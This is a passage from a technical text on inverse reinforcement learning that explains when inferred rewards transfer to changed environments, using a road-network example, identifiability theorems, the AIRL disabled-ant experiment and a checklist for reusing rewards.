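In the earlier small road network, a driver can take a direct road of four minutes or turn towards a junction one minute away. From the junction, a fast road takes two minutes and a slow one takes four. At a reward of −0.834 per minute, the driver turns 73 per cent of the time and, after turning, takes the fast road 84 per cent of the time.

We can replace this reward with the logarithms of those probabilities. The turn then has a reward of $\ln 0.732 = -0.31$, the direct road −1.32, the fast road −0.17 and the slow road −1.84. At the junction the soft value is $\ln(0.841+0.159) = 0$, so at home the driver compares −0.31 with −1.32 and turns 73 per cent of the time. This copied reward reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly, so no amount of data from this network could provide evidence against it.

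Suppose engineers rebuild the road so that the turn leads straight to the destination in one minute. The true reward predicts that the driver takes it with probability

$$\frac{e^{-0.834}}{e^{-0.834}+e^{-3.336}} = \frac{0.434}{0.434+0.036} \approx 0.92,$$

while the copied reward still predicts

$$\frac{0.732}{0.732+0.268} \approx 0.73.$$

The copied reward for the turn is the true reward of −0.83, plus the junction's soft value of −1.50, minus home's soft value of −2.02. The copied reward still includes the −1.50, even though the rest of the drive, which that value represents, no longer exists.

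Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the failure to shaping that is tied to the action. If the shaping depended on where the turn leads, it would use the destination's value of zero, and the prediction would return to 92 per cent. But a reward learned in the old network would be fitted without any example of a turn from home that ends at the destination, so its value for that turn would be an extrapolation.

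The shaping still cancels after some changes to the network, such as closing the fast road, because every remaining road leads where it did before.

| Reward | Turn taken, original network | Turn leads to destination | Fast road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, −0.834 per minute | 73% | 92% | 30% |
| Log of action probability | 73% | 73% | 30% |
| One unit of penalty moved from the fast and slow roads to the turn | 73% | 82% | 30% |

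The last reward fits because everyone who turns then takes exactly one of the other two roads, so the totals for all three routes stay the same. A closure is therefore a weak test of a reward, while a new link can reveal the error. Roadworks change how many minutes a road takes but not where it leads. A reward per minute can account for that change, unlike a table with one number per action.

### New goals in the same world

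New destinations are the easiest case. Without discounting, the shaping terms along a trip add up to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start, which is the same for every route between those two points. Even the copied reward, learned from trips to work, would rank the routes to a new address correctly, given enough data on the rarely used roads. It is therefore unsurprising that one set of weights worked for every destination in the Pittsburgh study, and this is little evidence that the weights would still work if the roads changed.

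Shaping does matter when the agent also chooses where to end up. Suppose a driver is indifferent between two cafés, both ten minutes from home, but one is five minutes closer to work. A reward that contains the soft value of getting to work gives the café nearer work a bonus of $5 \times 0.834 = 4.17$, so the predicted odds of choosing it are 65 to 1. With discounting, the potential left over at the end of a route also depends on the number of steps, so a non-zero potential at the new destination can distort the choice of route even when the destination is fixed.

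Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, trained agents to pick up a new goal from a single demonstration. The agent first practises alone, setting itself goals and learning to reach them, with no rewards or demonstrations. Later it watches one trajectory $\tau$, infers the goal $g$, and runs the policy it already has for that goal. If each goal comes with its own reward $R_g$, the inference is maximum entropy IRL with the goal as the only unknown:

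$$P(g\mid\tau) \propto P(g)\,\frac{e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z_g}.$$

Dividing by $Z_g$ corrects for how easily people reach a goal by accident. Suppose a town has 100 possible walks, all of which cross the main square, while only one ends in a certain courtyard. If reaching the goal is worth 2 units, someone who takes that one walk earns 2 units whichever place was the goal, so the reward alone can't distinguish the two goals. But $Z$ is $100e^2 \approx 739$ for the square and $99 + e^2 \approx 106$ for the courtyard, so the odds favour the courtyard by seven to one. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which leaves out $Z_g$, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing. Their own method did better than previous ones on goal-reaching and standard control tasks. However, it assumes that a single state can summarise the task, and it reuses policies trained in one environment.

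### What makes a reward recoverable

The simplest remedy is to define the reward in terms of features. If the reward is a weight $w$ times minutes, then the fast and slow roads are worth $2w$ and $4w$. The odds of taking the slow road at the junction then give $2w = \ln(0.159/0.841)$, so $w \approx -0.83$. One world is enough because no nonzero potential can turn one reward per minute into another here. This approach assumes that only minutes matter. Without such an assumption, a user needs one of the conditions below.

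**Rewards that depend only on the state.** Fu and colleagues restrict the reward to a function of the state. Suppose two such rewards, $r$ and $r'$, produce the same soft-optimal policy in a world with deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer show that there must be a function $f$ with

$$\gamma f(s') = r'(s) - r(s) + f(s)$$

for every possible move from $s$ to $s'$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so all the states that can follow $s$ have the same $f$. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When all states are linked, $f$ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

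The condition is easy to fail. One example is a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring cell. White cells lead only to black ones and black cells only to white ones, so no white cell is linked to a black one. Adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from that of every black one changes none of the agent's decisions. But in a new world with a "stay" action, an agent with the altered reward might stay on a white cell. If the original world had included that action, all the cells would have been linked and the problem would not have arisen.

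The road network also fails the linking condition, even if we treat road segments as states and attach the rewards to them. Nothing links the fast and slow roads to the destination, so the table's third reward can move a unit of penalty between segments. Cao and colleagues add that when outcomes involve chance, the states must be linked and the actions must also have as many independent sets of transition probabilities as there are possible next states. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot simulations and Atari games satisfy the linking condition. The true reward must also depend only on the state, which rules out a penalty for turns unless the state records the previous road.

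*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between recovering the total reward of each trajectory and recovering the reward of each action. With deterministic dynamics and one starting state, the maximum entropy model always determines the totals, up to a shared constant. It determines the action rewards only if the trajectories are varied enough to solve for them from the totals. The road network has three totals and four action rewards, so its action rewards can't be determined.

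Trips with a fixed number of steps can supply the variety, provided the reward doesn't change over time and the observer records how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterministic worlds. Suppose the start lies on two loops whose lengths $R$ and $R'$ have no common factor, every state is at most $d$ steps away, and the reward at the end is known. Then a horizon of

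$$T \ge d + RR'$$

determines the reward up to a constant. In their example with three places, the start lies on loops of two and three steps and everything is one step away, so seven steps suffice. The loops matter because they let the agent reach every state at the same time, by paths that visit the other states different numbers of times.

Random transitions can make even the weaker level unattainable. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, the agent's behaviour contains no information about which states it prefers.

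**A known anchor action.** Suppose we know the reward $r(s,a_0)$ of one action $a_0$ in every state. Rearranging the formula for all fitting rewards gives

$$v = (I-\gamma P_{a_0})^{-1}\big(r_{a_0} - \ln\pi_{a_0}\big),$$

where each symbol without a state stands for a list over all states. This fixes $v$, and so every other reward. In the road network, knowing that the direct and slow roads are each worth −3.336 gives the junction a value of $-3.336 - \ln 0.159 = -1.50$, and the turn comes out at −0.834, as it should.

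A wrong anchor can make predictions much less accurate than those from the copied reward. If we assume that those two roads are worth zero, the model predicts that only 30 per cent of drivers will take the one-minute turn after rebuilding, compared with 73 per cent from the copied reward. Setting an anchor to zero is reasonable for an action like leaving a market for good, but not for a four-minute drive.

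### Watching the same demonstrator in two worlds

Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the reward is the same in both. In the road network, the turn's advantage over the direct road before rebuilding is $\ln(0.732/0.268) = 1.00$, which includes the junction's soft value. After rebuilding, the advantage is 2.50 and no longer includes that value. The junction's soft value must therefore be −1.50, so the fast road's reward is $\ln 0.841 - 1.50 = -1.67$ and the slow road's is −3.34. This leaves undetermined only a constant added to both choices at home, which every trip includes once.

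Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theorem into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. The unknowns are the soft values of all $|S|$ states in both worlds, and every action in every state gives one equation. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

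Here $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two worlds. The worlds needn't differ much. On a grid of 100 cells, it was enough for moves to go astray at random with probability 0.4 in one world and 0.2 in the other. A single world can even be enough if the demonstrators discount the future differently.

Small errors in estimated dynamics can make the test pass when it should fail. If each estimated transition table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2m}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors. With four actions, a larger discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

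We can't fully recover the reward if part of it depends on something the agent can't influence, however many worlds we watch. A bonus for sunny days, for example, doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because the agent can't change the weather. The bonus will also do no harm in any new world where the weather is still beyond the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues make the general point with a test that is less strict than full recovery. If watching the demonstrator in the new world would narrow down the reward no further, then every reward that fits the old worlds already predicts behaviour correctly in the new one. Closing the fast road is an example.

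In their experiments on a grid with wind, the reward was never fully recoverable, but after watching experts under four different wind patterns, they could train an optimal policy for a pattern they had not seen. They also simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With two worlds, the matrix had a rank of 552, but recovering the reward requires a rank of 799. Additional worlds could not make the reward recoverable, but assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment made it recoverable exactly.

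### Choosing which worlds to watch

When environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. A robotics laboratory, for example, can alter the weight of an object or the friction of a table in minutes, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration.

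They measure a world's information by the curvature of its soft value with respect to the reward weights. If the curvature is zero in some direction, no number of demonstrations in that world can determine that combination of weights. For a single choice between two routes, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking one of them. An even split is about 25 times as informative as a 99-to-1 split if the routes' features differ by the same amount.

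The method first cycles through all the available worlds to get a rough estimate, then collects demonstrations in the world where they would add the most information relative to what it has already collected. With high probability, the worst shortfall in any of these worlds falls roughly as $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, regardless of the number of worlds. In a world outside the set, some error can remain no matter how many rounds are run. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

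The guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature. Villin and colleagues show that the results still hold when the assumed temperature is wrong, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short.

### The disabled ant

In the best-known transfer experiment with a neural-network reward, Fu and colleagues recorded a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, learned a reward with AIRL, and then disabled and shrank its two front legs. The old gait no longer works on this body. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

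| What they carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward, new policy trained on it | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward of the state only, new policy | 130.3 |
| Adversarial version of guided cost learning, state-only reward, new policy | −43.4 |
| The same, reward of state and action, new policy | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. With the other methods, it did not move forward at all, although GAIL had imitated the intact ant slightly better than AIRL did. In a second test, Fu and colleagues moved the gap in a maze wall from one side to the other, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action led the agent back to the old, blocked path, the same error as at the changed junction but in a larger environment.

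The comparison with GAIL gives AIRL an advantage, because AIRL used its inferred reward to train a new policy in the new body, whereas GAIL reused its old policy unchanged. The result shows that an inferred reward can be worth retraining on, though retraining alone isn't enough, since guided cost learning also retrained and failed. AIRL also reached only about 41 per cent of the score achieved by training on the true reward.

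Others have had trouble reproducing this result. *f-IRL* (2020) reports failing to match AIRL's published performance on the same ant, so its comparison uses Fu and colleagues' figures. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes such problems to the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL rather than to AIRL's design. It recommends inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's actions, then training in the new environment with one that reuses older experience. If that is right, a poor transfer score may be due to the choice of algorithm as much as to the inferred reward.

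Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance in the setting where the reward was learned. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. The standard version of this task includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward can't express directly.

### Disturbances while acting

Entropy can also help an agent cope with unexpected changes, though this benefit has little to do with inference. Suppose a delivery robot can pass a pillar on either side, and someone blocks the left. A robot that always goes left is stuck, but one that picks a side at random gets through half the time and, if it can try again, will soon succeed without new training.

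Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues used this idea for pretraining in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017). Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, adds an entropy term to the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that this term keeps the learner trying every action. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for speed in any direction. A policy trained without the entropy term can settle on one direction, but theirs learned to run in many. This made it a better starting point for learning to run down a particular corridor, because it already ran in the right direction some of the time.

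Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave the idea a theorem in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. For a single choice, it comes down to an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) = \min_{\tilde r}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a e^{r(a)-\tilde r(a)} \le 1.$$

The left-hand side is reward plus entropy. The right-hand side is the reward the agent can count on if an opponent sees its policy and then replaces $r$ with the worst $\tilde r$ in a limited set. If a robot can go left or right and both are equally good, then, ignoring a constant, the opponent may lower the reward for one direction by up to $\ln 2 = 0.69$ units but must raise the other by more. Lowering the reward for left by 0.5 means raising the reward for right by at least 1.05. A robot that always goes left can therefore lose up to 0.69, while one that splits evenly loses nothing.

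This protection covers only the kinds of disturbance that the formula determines, and the user can adjust only their size, through the temperature. Blocking the left side completely lowers the reward by far more than 0.69 units, so the identity doesn't cover the example that makes the idea attractive. For disturbances to the dynamics, the theorem applies to a transformed reward, built from the logarithm of the original, and gives only a lower bound on performance. Variety also lengthens the average trip on ordinary days, from 3 minutes if the driver always takes the fastest route to 3.5 if the driver uses all three.

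Whatever its size, the benefit comes from acting with entropy under a given reward, and the same benefit would come with a handwritten reward. In IRL, the entropy term describes how the demonstrator chooses. It doesn't make the inferred reward more accurate, and the temperature that best describes a careless driver may not be the one that best protects a robot. Someone who has inferred a reward can train a new agent on it with or without an entropy bonus.

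### Before reusing a reward

The following checks go roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. List what will change. If the new world only removes actions, or has a single new destination and no discounting, shaping does no harm. If an action will lead somewhere new, the remaining checks matter much more.
2. Look for features that moved together in the old data and will separate in the new world, as minutes and petrol do once drivers switch to electric cars. Be wary too of feature values well outside the recorded range.
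3. For a reward with a free number per action, draw several random potentials $\Phi$ and add $\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to it. All the results fit the old data equally well. If they predict different behaviour in the new world, the data don't determine the answer, and the user needs features, an anchor or a second world.
4. For a neural-network reward, refit from several random starts, train a new policy on each reward in the new world, and compare the policies there. Agreement in the old world is no reassurance.
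5. Carry over the temperature, the discount factor and the treatment of trip endings together with the reward.
6. Ask whether the demonstrators understood the old world, since a reward fitted to mistaken beliefs has those mistakes built in.
7. Collect a few demonstrations in the new world before relying on the predictions. After the rebuilding of the junction, fifty trips would include about 46 by the new link under the true reward and about 37 under the copied one, which is usually enough to tell them apart.
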